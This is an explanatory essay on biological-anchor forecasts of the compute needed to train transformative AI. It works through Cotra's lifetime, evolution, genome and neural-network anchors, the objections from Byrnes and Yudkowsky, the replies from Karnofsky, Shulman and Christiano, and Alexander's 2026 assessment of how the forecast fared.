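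A network of 100 million parameters, a typical size for such entries, takes about 8e18 FLOP to read 100 million words 100 times (own arithmetic). That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the lifetime compute based on Carlsmith's estimate. The lifetime anchor assumes a learner with both a child's data and a brain's compute, and neither the entrants nor the developers of the largest models trained one. The entrants used about as many words as a child encounters but far less compute than a brain, while the developers matched the brain's compute but used thousands of times as many words.

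### What a newborn brain already holds

The main objection to the lifetime anchor is that it leaves out evolution. A baby does not begin with random connections, as a neural network usually does. Evolution shaped nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and if a baby inherits the results, childhood is only the last stage of its training and the one that takes the least compute. Similarly, AI researchers use a lot of compute to pre-train a large model and then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it for a particular purpose with a little more data. On this view, the lifetime anchor covers the compute for fine-tuning but not for pre-training.

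*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay by the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, compares the genome to the code that programmers write to train and run a network. In this analogy, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained model. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work of writing the code, so it has no counterpart in the training run.

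The size of the genome partly supports him. Cotra puts it at about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 450 times as much, and storing one byte per synapse for a brain with 1e14 synapses would take about 130,000 genomes (own arithmetic). So the genome can't contain a trained brain the way a file contains a trained model, which Moravec had also argued.

A small genome can still carry a lot of valuable information. The code that trains a language model is much shorter than 750 megabytes, so the genome has ample room for rules about what to attend to and what to want. A program's length is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find, since a few lines of code may take years of failed attempts to produce.

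Byrnes expects people to find the brain's learning algorithm by ordinary engineering rather than automated search. He argues that automated search works well when the thing sought is complicated but quick to test, such as a network that recognises trucks, because a computer can try millions of versions. Each test of a learning algorithm, however, may take weeks on a large computer, and the working principles tend to be simple enough for a person to think of. He points out that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms, including the one behind AlphaStar, and used automated search at most to adjust a few settings.

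That record shows that people can design useful learning algorithms, but not that they can design one as efficient as a child's, which nobody has done. Still, if Byrnes is right, a developer has to replace evolution's contribution only once, through research, and each training run after that can use about as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime.

### Byrnes's reply to Cotra

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes (2021) examined what would follow from three assumptions, which he said he did not fully believe: human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike deep neural networks, people could understand this algorithm but do not yet, and somebody will work it out before transformative AI arrives by another route.

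Under these assumptions, two of Cotra's doubts are no longer persuasive. Data requirements measured on neural networks need not apply to a different kind of learner. Nobody knows how to build a brain-like machine, which is why companies have not bought one for $10 million.

Byrnes also rejected her factor of 1,000, arguing in part that it counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a *computer* needs to match a brain. In Byrnes's example, a computer that performs 5e9 operations per joule draws 200 kilowatts at 1e15 FLOP/s, 10,000 times as much as the brain's 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply this by another 1,000 because human technologies are generally less efficient than natural ones.

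This is a fair criticism of the comparison with manufacturing, but it does not address Cotra's argument from data. GPT-3 needed so much text because of how it learns, and no conversion between neurons and FLOP accounts for that. Byrnes avoids the problem by assuming an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain, so most of the factor of 1,000 depends on whether someone finds such an algorithm.

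He went further and guessed that the true factor would end up well below one. A programmer who understands what a circuit does can usually replace it with code that needs much less compute. For example, some animals have rings of neurons that produce a steady rhythm, which a program can reproduce with a single line that computes a sine wave. The argument is strongest against high estimates that include a lot of biology, and weaker against Carlsmith's 1e15, which already leaves much of it out.

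Byrnes concluded that, once researchers understood the algorithm, training might plausibly (with a probability above about 25 per cent) cost less than $10 million, and that reliable industrial systems might be less than ten years away. He thought one or two full-length runs might be enough, after many smaller experiments. A run need not take 30 years. AlphaStar's training used 1e23 FLOP in 14 days, so the same hardware could do 1e24 in 140 days, if a brain-like algorithm can spread its work over many chips as well as AlphaStar's training did. He expected most of the machine's experience to come from videos, books and simulations.

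### Evidence that would decide

A newborn may fall somewhere between knowing almost everything important and having only a learning rule. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes its author's 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain. A cost function is a quantity that a learner tries to minimize, such as a language model's loss. These built-in goals would steer different parts of the cortex towards what an animal needs to learn. The essay presents Byrnes's later work as a related picture, in which one part of the brain learns during life and another steers it. Byrnes therefore does not claim that babies start with nothing, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes reward design as the central problem for anyone building a machine that works this way.

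The disagreement is then about which part of the inheritance saves the most learning. Built-in facts, such as what a face looks like, save a fixed amount of data, so a machine without them can catch up once and for all, as Cotra noted. A better learning rule or a better set of goals saves data on everything the learner meets for the rest of its life. If facts were the main advantage, a large training run would soon make up for a machine's lack of them, and people and machines would then learn at about the same rate.

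One test is to compare people and machines on skills that evolution can't have prepared anyone for, such as algebra, programming or an unfamiliar video game. People learn these from far fewer examples than a network that starts from random parameters, but an adult brings decades of other learning to a new game. A fairer test would measure how much practice a broadly trained model needs to reach the same level. If the person still needs much less, innate knowledge of faces and grammar is unlikely to be the reason, and the learning rule becomes the better explanation.

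The experiments on rewired ferrets that Bostrom described suggest that much of the cortex uses one general rule, but they don't show where that rule's goals come from. In several species, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and evidence from mice suggests they help prepare the visual system to detect motion. If this kind of preparation is common, the genome supplies some of the brain's training data as well as its learning code, and inherited knowledge becomes hard to separate from learned knowledge.

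The most direct test would be to train a large network on one child's worth of sights, sounds and words, using about as much compute as a brain, and see how much it learns. Success with a simple, general design would show that a newborn needs to inherit little beyond what engineers could write themselves. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might lack inherited knowledge or just have a worse learning rule than the brain's. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding built-in expectations or goals one at a time and measuring how much each reduces the data needed.

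## How large a training run is evolution?

The lifetime anchor leaves out natural selection, which may be mostly responsible for human intelligence. The evolution anchor includes it by adding up every operation nervous systems performed, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

The anchor treats natural selection as a search. Brains vary slightly in each generation, and animals whose brains serve them well tend to leave more offspring. A programmer who wanted to repeat this search on a computer would have to run each brain long enough to see how well the animal fared. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that such tests usually take more computation than any other part of an evolutionary program. The anchor therefore counts the computation the brains performed, not the number of animals or mutations.

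### Cotra's calculation

Cotra made this one of her six hypotheses. It supposes that engineers' network designs and training methods save very little compared with rerunning natural selection from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. She needed three quantities:

- **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, and animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago. She rounded this to 1e16 seconds.
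- **Animals alive at once.** Nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*, number between 1e20 and 1e22. She took 1e21 as the typical population.
- **Operations per animal.** *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed each worm 1e4 FLOP/s.

The worms together perform 1e25 FLOP/s, and over 1e16 seconds that comes to 1e41 FLOP.

In a 2026 retrospective on the forecast, the essayist Scott Alexander gives the evolution figure as 1e45. Cotra's report repeatedly gives it as 1e41, which follows from the report's inputs. The forecaster Ege Erdil reached 1e45 by a different method, based on the Earth's energy supply, but it is unclear whether Alexander's figure comes from him.

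At 1e25 FLOP/s, the nervous systems of the past performed as much computation every 50 seconds as Grok 4's entire training run. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train language models, performs about 1.4e12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, 1e41 operations would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 18,000 years (own arithmetic).

### Worms, insects and people

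Humans hardly affect the total. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematodes, but the human population was tiny until recently. Shulman and Bostrom put it below 1e7 before agriculture, which gives at most 1e22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' share. At that rate, 300,000 years of human thought add up to about 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor (own arithmetic). The total therefore hardly depends on the human brain's speed, which is so important to the lifetime anchor. It does depend on the number of nematodes, and a tenfold error there changes it tenfold.

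Insects may add as much to the total as worms. Shulman and Bostrom put their number at 1e19. If each had the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, and each neuron took 1,000 FLOP/s to simulate, insects would perform 1e27 FLOP/s, a hundred times Cotra's figure for nematodes. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. With 3,000 each, the figure falls to 3e25 (own arithmetic). Cotra's nematode figure also assumes less compute per neuron, which works out at 33 FLOP/s for each of a worm's 302 neurons. On any of these assumptions, animals with very small brains contribute far more than humans did.

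### Earlier estimates

Moravec had argued since the 1970s that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. Shulman and Bostrom asked how much computing power this argument needs if the engineers simply copy evolution's method. They cite two earlier writers on the scale of the search. Eric Baum very roughly estimated in 2004 that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have lived on Earth, and Shane Legg wrote in 2008 that evolution's full computing resources were far out of reach but that people could repeat its progress with much less.

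Their own estimate starts from 1e24 insect neurons alive at any time, raised to 1e25 to include all other animals. The compute needed per neuron depends on the model. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a realistic electrical one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models increase the requirement by three or four orders of magnitude, and models that treat groups of neurons together reduce it by two or three. They concluded that a computer would need between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year.

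These are speeds, so they cannot be compared directly with Cotra's total. Over a year, or about 3e7 seconds, they amount to 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. The low end also looks too low. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the lowest-compute option in the paper, simulating 1e25 neurons a billion times faster than life takes 1e34 FLOP/s, or 3e41 FLOP over the year (own arithmetic). This corrected figure fits better with the paper's statement that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. At the paper's assumed rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century would take the fastest supercomputer of the time from 1e16 to about 1e31 FLOP/s, which reaches the published low end but not 1e34 FLOP/s.

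In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 somebody on the internet added up all the computation in brains before modern humans and got 1e43 operations. He gives no name, and he says in a footnote that he has forgotten the exact figure, which was "10^40-something". The original calculation remains unidentified. His recollection suggests that someone was using brains to estimate the compute needed to produce a mind, rather than to run one, well over a decade before Cotra.

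### One planet's luck

All these totals describe the history of a single planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this sample is biased. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 ever produced intelligence, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. In that case, a programmer rerunning Earth's history might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one of them.

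Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of their kind. All such observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the fact that it evolved on ours is no evidence that it evolves easily. The rival self-indication assumption adds that people should favour theories in which more observers like them exist. There would be far more such observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data.

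Under the self-sampling assumption, the useful evidence comes from events that observers would not necessarily find. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so the evolution of memory and tool use from primitive nervous systems was probably not a fluke. The evolution of nervous systems may still have been a fluke, since all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that could never have evolved into a human one.

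The timing of intelligence on Earth also gives some evidence about how much luck it required. If intelligence depended on many very improbable steps, the rare planets that developed it would usually do so near the end of their habitable period. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans evolved. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have developed intelligence this early. Hundreds of such steps are therefore very unlikely, though a few are possible.

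*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes Erdil's attempt to correct the anchor for this. He concluded that the correction should raise the anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, to 1e47. The correction might be zero if the abilities that matter most evolved within the last ten million years, because improbable steps would tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart.

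### Limits from energy

Erdil's figure of 1e45 FLOP comes from treating the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. The planet's energy budget is about 4e24 joules a year, and Landauer's principle limits how many bits that energy could erase. Erdil then greatly reduced this limit to account for the many bit erasures each FLOP requires, the inefficiency of real physical systems, the energy that evolution never used, and the Earth's temperature. That left 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

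Ahuja and Schmidt, who wrote their review during a two-month mentorship project, used the energy efficiency of a human instead of Landauer's principle. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight must have done less computing than a joule used by a person. Their upper limits are 2e40 FLOP using the whole body's efficiency and 6e40 using the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their best guesses, 2e37 and 9e37, are at least a thousand times below Cotra's estimate.

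The method as described does not produce these limits. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would give 2e47 FLOP, about three million times the higher limit (own arithmetic). The published limits must depend on further assumptions that the review does not explain, such as the share of sunlight's energy that reaches nervous systems. That share is surely small, but the limits are only as reliable as the estimate of it. Energy alone does not rule out 1e41 FLOP, since Cotra's worms would need less than two millionths of the sunlight if they computed as efficiently as human brains.

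Ahuja and Schmidt also doubt that the computation that took place in animals is the right thing to measure, because engineers repeating the process would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested using existing software to estimate how much computation that would add. A billion years of the video game *Minecraft* would add roughly 5e27 FLOP, and a billion years of a global atmospheric model about 4e29. Both are negligible compared with 1e41, but neither program could simulate 1e21 interacting worms.

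At the other extreme, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Meandering Moose, argues that a true upper bound must include every organism and its surroundings down to the molecules. It assumes one FLOP per second for each atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover the rest of the living world. The result is 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt find the factor of a million arbitrary and the compute per atom much too low.

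| Estimate | Basis | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | Energy, at human efficiency | 2e37 and 9e37 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper limits | Energy, at human efficiency | 2e40 and 6e40 |
| Cotra | Nervous systems | 1e41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | Nervous systems | 3e38 to 3e51 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | Nervous systems | 3e41 to 3e51 |
| Unknown author, as Yudkowsky recalls | Brains before modern humans | About 1e43 |
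| Erdil | Energy, with deductions from Landauer's limit | 1e45 |
| Meandering Moose | Atoms | 1e60 |

(The totals for Shulman and Bostrom are own arithmetic.)

### A cap or a central guess?

Most of the computation in Cotra's total took place in nematodes, and it did not contribute to human intelligence because their line separated from ours more than half a billion years ago. Suppose that the species on the direct human line numbered a billion animals at a time, each with a brain that performed 1e11 FLOP/s. Their total would be about 1e36 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the anchor (own arithmetic; both inputs are guesses, chosen only to show the size of the effect).

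An estimate of evolution's compute should count some of the dead ends, because nobody half a billion years ago could have known which lineage would produce intelligence, and a programmer would have had to run the others as well. It shouldn't count all of them, since a programmer who wanted intelligence would stop running a branch that had shown no progress for a hundred million years. Cotra herself notes that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, and that a search for intelligence probably never needed so many.

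Selection also provides a weak training signal. An animal's whole life, including everything its brain computed, affects the next generation only through the number of its offspring, which depends heavily on luck. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, a population that reproduces without sex gains about one bit of useful information per generation. With sex, it can gain up to roughly the square root of the genome's size, which for *C. elegans* is on the order of 10,000 bits. A species of 1e15 such worms, with a new generation every three days, would perform about 3e24 FLOP for each generation's gain, or as much as three human brains perform in a lifetime by Carlsmith's estimate (own arithmetic). Backpropagation, by contrast, computes a correction for every parameter in a network from each batch of examples.

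Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolution's selection was for things other than intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Intelligence also uses energy and slows growth, so selection often worked against it. They thought that engineers who avoided this waste might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between these figures. From Cotra's total, a saving of 10 would leave 1e31 FLOP. A saving of 25 would leave 1e16, or ten seconds of one human brain, so a saving that large makes sense only against the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range (own arithmetic).

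These objections all suggest that 1e41 is too high as a central guess. Yudkowsky thought the earlier figure of 1e43 was a predictable overestimate for a similar reason. Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of compute, and the method appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind.

The figure is more useful as an upper bound. Anyone who claims that human-level AI needs 1e50 FLOP has to explain why engineers would need a billion times as much computation as evolution, which has no foresight. Cotra supports this argument with past results in machine learning. She estimates that training AlphaStar took less computation than animals performed in one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar would have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

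The evolution estimate is not a strict upper bound, because it leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment and the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Cotra put the chance that the methods of 2020 would need more compute than this estimate at about 10 per cent. She could see a case for 25 per cent but not for 50.

She nevertheless gave the hypothesis a probability distribution with a median of 1e41 and a long tail towards lower values. She decided against a lower median, partly to make up for computation she had not counted, such as the work of DNA inside early animals' cells. She also thought it odd for a hypothesis about inefficient methods to require less compute than the 1e38 she estimated for training a brain-sized network on tasks that take about a year to judge. These are reasons of convenience and consistency, and she had spent less time on this hypothesis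 than on any other. She gave it a weight of 10 per cent, which limits the effect of any error on her overall forecast.

### The genome as a list of parameters

Evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they produce, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra's genome anchor estimates the compute needed for a similar search by machine learning. The model would have as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, but would run at 1e16 FLOP/s, somewhat more than she estimates for a brain.

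Selection judges a genome by how its owner does over years of life, so Cotra assumed a long effective horizon, which is the amount of experience a system must process, on average, to learn whether a change to it helped. She let it range from 1 to 32 years, averaging about five. The training compute is then

running speed × effective horizon × number of trials

or 1e16 FLOP/s × 1.7e8 seconds × about 2e9 trials. The median comes to 3e33 FLOP, some 30 million times less than the evolution anchor. She took the number of trials from the way that data requirements grow with the size of existing networks, and it works out at two or three per parameter (own arithmetic).

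Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build such a model. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million operations a second, whereas a parameter in an ordinary network takes part in at most about a thousand. Designers would need to know how a genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally compact. Nobody knows whether gradient descent, which trains today's networks through small corrections, could train such a model. She found it more plausible that an ordinary large network might need only about a genome's worth of years-long lessons and could learn everything else from short ones.

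She tested the idea by considering mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. She supposed that a model would have to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as well as a person does. If the size of the mouse genome determined the compute needed, training such a model should have taken about 2.7e23 FLOP, or roughly $2 million, but nobody had built a model with that ability by 2020. Later models can learn some new tasks within a single session, but their developers used far more compute to train them. She gave the genome anchor a weight of 10 per cent.

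The genome's size may also be the wrong measure of what evolution had to find, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, estimated that a blueprint for human intelligence, as opposed to that of an unintelligent animal, needs only 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on the model. If data needs grow with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, as Cotra assumed, these figures would lower the anchor to between 2e29 and 2e30 FLOP (own arithmetic). But the blueprint builds on a working animal, while Cotra's model would start from nothing.

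## Did Cotra's training-based forecast correct the early mistake?

Moravec and Kurzweil treated the brain's speed as the speed that computers had to reach. In her 2020 report, Cotra used it to estimate how large a neural network running at roughly that speed would be, and then how much compute would be needed to train a network of that size. Three of her six hypotheses work this way, and she assigns them a combined probability of 65 per cent. They include the training compute that the early forecasts left out, but they still depend on an estimate of how fast the brain computes.

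### From brain speed to training compute

Cotra started from 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it tenfold to 1e16 to allow for 2020 network designs that were cruder than the brain's. Her unit is FLOP per *subjective second*, the computation a model needs to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. Running the model much faster than a person during training shortens training but does not change the total computation.

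She then estimated how many parameters the model would have. A typical network uses about 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input. A model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses carry signals, how fast people read, and how quickly fighter pilots react. These ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3e14, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

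Larger networks need more training data, so the full calculation is

training compute = running cost per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of samples

or, in symbols,

C = F × H × KP^α

F is the running cost, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how fast the need for data grows with network size. Cotra estimated them from theory and experiments with existing networks, and one of her examples uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values, a network with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 samples. If each sample takes one second of experience, training takes 1e16 × 1 × 6.5e14, or 6.5e30 FLOP (own arithmetic). That is the low end of her medians, which range from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP depending on the horizon.

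The low end agrees well with later evidence on data requirements. Under Chinchilla's rule, which appeared two years later, a network of this size needs 6e15 tokens. Reading them at ten tokens a second takes 6e14 seconds, almost exactly what Cotra's formula gives (own arithmetic).

As under Chinchilla's rule, an error in the estimate of the brain's speed changes both F and P. Training compute rises as F to the power of 1.8, so the 200-fold difference between Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's speed and Kurzweil's becomes a difference of about 14,000-fold in training compute (own arithmetic).

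### How long a model waits for feedback

The effective horizon, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped, depends on the task. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customer service calls, first on text from the internet, then on transcripts of past calls, and finally on ratings that customers give at the end of each call. Cotra expected the effective horizon to be much shorter than the few minutes it might take for a rating to arrive. Most of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and the next word is usually enough to tell whether it has done that. The right reply also tends to depend on what the customer has just said.

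Her contrasting example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so the developer has to let the model play for about an hour to find out whether an adjustment has made it learn faster. Cotra assumed a fairly small model, with 3e9 parameters and using 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and estimated that training it would take 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. If feedback came after one second instead of an hour, training the same network would take 3,600 times less compute, about 6e21 FLOP (own arithmetic).

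Cotra thought a transformative model might well need long horizons, because it would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. Gradient descent learns far less efficiently. OpenAI's program for the strategy game *Dota 2* trained on 7,000 years of play, while professional players practise for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a training algorithm as efficient as a human learner, so she thought they would have to use an inefficient algorithm to train a model that could itself learn efficiently. Evolution seems to have produced this ability in animals through selection over generations lasting months or years, so she took months or years as a naive first guess for the horizon.

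Several things could shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can reward behaviour that usually pays off later, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model may also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into a long argument, or learn a strategy on small problems that carries over to large ones. The long-term part of a skill may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's *Dota* program played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although Cotra says a game takes about 20 minutes. The program was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre long-term strategy.

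Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years plausible. By this report's arithmetic, training her brain-sized network takes 6.5e30 FLOP with a horizon of one second, 2.3e34 with one hour, and 2e38 with one year.

### The forecast

She split the neural network hypothesis into three by horizon length and weighted all six hypotheses as follows:

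| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, after weeks to years | 15% |
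| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first animals | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that the methods of 2020 would need more compute than any of these hypotheses allows.

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra projected the price of computing, how much developers would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would lower the requirement. At the 2020 price of about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, even the network with a one-second horizon would have cost $65 trillion to train (own arithmetic), so the forecast relied on decades of growth. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports that it gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says that Cotra had brought her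 own estimate forward to 2040 by 2022.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky believed that Cotra had repeated Moravec's error with a more elaborate calculation. In an imaginary exchange in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a forecaster who, around 2006, added up the computation used by evolution claims to have corrected Moravec, who had left out the computation needed to create an intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that the real mistake remains, because both forecasters assume that engineers will need about as much computation as biology did, although machines will use it in a completely different way.

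Yudkowsky argues that although a brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People know enough about cells and chips to see that the two use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. He claims that comparing computation seems more sensible only because of this ignorance, and that anyone who understood both systems would dismiss that comparison just as quickly.

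In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but nothing comparable for the other two factors. Biology is evidence only of how much computing power evolution needed, and engineers need less and less as they learn more.

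Cotra's model did assume that the compute needed for a given task would fall, halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought no steady rate could represent a change of method. Applied to the past, Cotra's rate implies that researchers using 2006 techniques could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and they had no standard way to turn a lot of extra compute into better results. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Yudkowsky expected developers to find methods that needed less compute again, especially if the existing ones would not succeed until 2050.

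Yudkowsky uses the same history to defend Moravec on one point. A character who speaks for Open Philanthropy finds it obvious that a forecast that leaves out training compute must be far too early. Yudkowsky replies that this seems obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and it played chess, perhaps after some tuning. Training that uses millions or billions of times as much computation as a single use of the system became normal only later. If he is right, training compute is a requirement of one particular method, and a forecaster in 1988 had no reason to single it out. This defense gives Moravec too little credit, because he did expect a large factory computer to train his robots, though with far less computation than anything in Cotra's range.

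Yudkowsky also denies that Cotra's figure is a reliable upper limit, because a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size might stop improving not far above the level of GPT-3. The Open Philanthropy character objects that he can hardly also claim the estimate is bound to be too high. Yudkowsky concedes the point. He says that the method provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and that he believes for other reasons that 2050 is too late.

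For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested a scale from evolution's total computation to that of a single brain. People who knew nothing about designing minds would have to rerun evolution. Gradient descent had already moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain, and further discoveries would move it closer. On this scale, the compute needed for training is moving towards Moravec's figure. Yudkowsky did not think this was a sound way to get a date either.

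### What the replies answer

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacks assumptions about how developers will build transformative AI, which the report explicitly does not make. Cotra estimated what would be enough with known methods, so she would not be contradicted if someone found a more efficient method and AI arrived sooner. Karnofsky also accepted that the report need not change the minds of people who have separate reasons to expect AI soon. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found but still valued the method as a way to set limits on the date.

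This defence answers the complaint that nobody will build AI by training a brain-sized network with the algorithms of 2020. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's doubt that such a network would work at all, because an amount of training compute is an upper limit only if it would produce a human-level system. Also, while the evolution hypothesis can reasonably be read as giving a limit, the report's best-known result is a median date, which most readers will take as a best guess.

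Carl Shulman defended the choice of compute in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that a forecaster who works from inputs should give compute the most attention because, over the history of AI, the computing power available to researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He added that more compute also speeds up the growth of knowledge, because researchers can run more experiments and develop algorithms that would have been useless on slower machines. He accused Yudkowsky of sliding from the claim that hardware is not the only cause of progress to the claim that it is not a major one. He also thought Moravec's methods looked fairly good in hindsight, since an AI boom that depended heavily on computing power had arrived at roughly the right scale, if some years late.

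The researcher Vanessa Kosoy responded by asking whether any amount of compute would let the simple chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm makes good use of extra compute only up to some limit, and that new algorithms mainly raise that limit. Compute can then account for most of the measured progress even though new algorithms were needed to make use of it. Kosoy pointed out that this supports Shulman's argument but weakens Cotra's forecast. If every algorithm has such a limit, the algorithms of 2020 may reach theirs well before 3e14 parameters, and their replacements may need a quite different amount of training.

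Experiments with chess programs that Paul Christiano described in the same discussion support both sides. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have let a rival win that tournament with about 50 times less computing power. Hardware improved by far more than a thousandfold over the same period, so it contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard. But more hardware could not realistically have brought the old program up to the 2015 standard. Algorithms therefore matter more for a new achievement than for an old one, and human-level AI would be a new achievement.

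Christiano's main reply was that anyone who says a forecasting method never works should name a better one, and he thought forecasts based on biological comparisons had a relatively good record against the alternatives. He also thought Yudkowsky had misread the date in *Mind Children*, which would remove the most prominent failure from the list. These points answer the claim in Yudkowsky's title but not the argument about 20 watts, and Christiano did not set out a systematic comparison.

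Cotra explained in the discussion what she meant by a falling compute requirement. She imagined a strong research team, about as large as the one behind AlphaGo, starting work in a given year with a few years and unlimited money. The requirement for that year is the compute the team would buy. The team may invent new methods, so she was not claiming that the published techniques of 2006 could match AlphaGo. She thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she was unsure of the ratios. Her definition meets Yudkowsky's test against history, but it also makes the rate of progress very hard to measure, because nobody can observe what such a team would have achieved in an earlier year.

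None of these replies fully answers the comparison with the brain's power supply, though the formula provides part of an answer. K and α come from artificial networks, and researchers have measured how those networks improve with more computation, which links compute to performance without relying on biology. But the measurements do not show how large a network must be to do what a person does. Cotra based that size on the brain, and Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to that step.

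### How the forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges that Cotra's report got the hard parts right. Larger training runs produced most of the progress after 2020, the scaling laws mostly held, and no new approach replaced deep learning. But the report's median forecast, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. He attributes the error to underestimating the growth of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Using a 2025 comparison by John Crox, he writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

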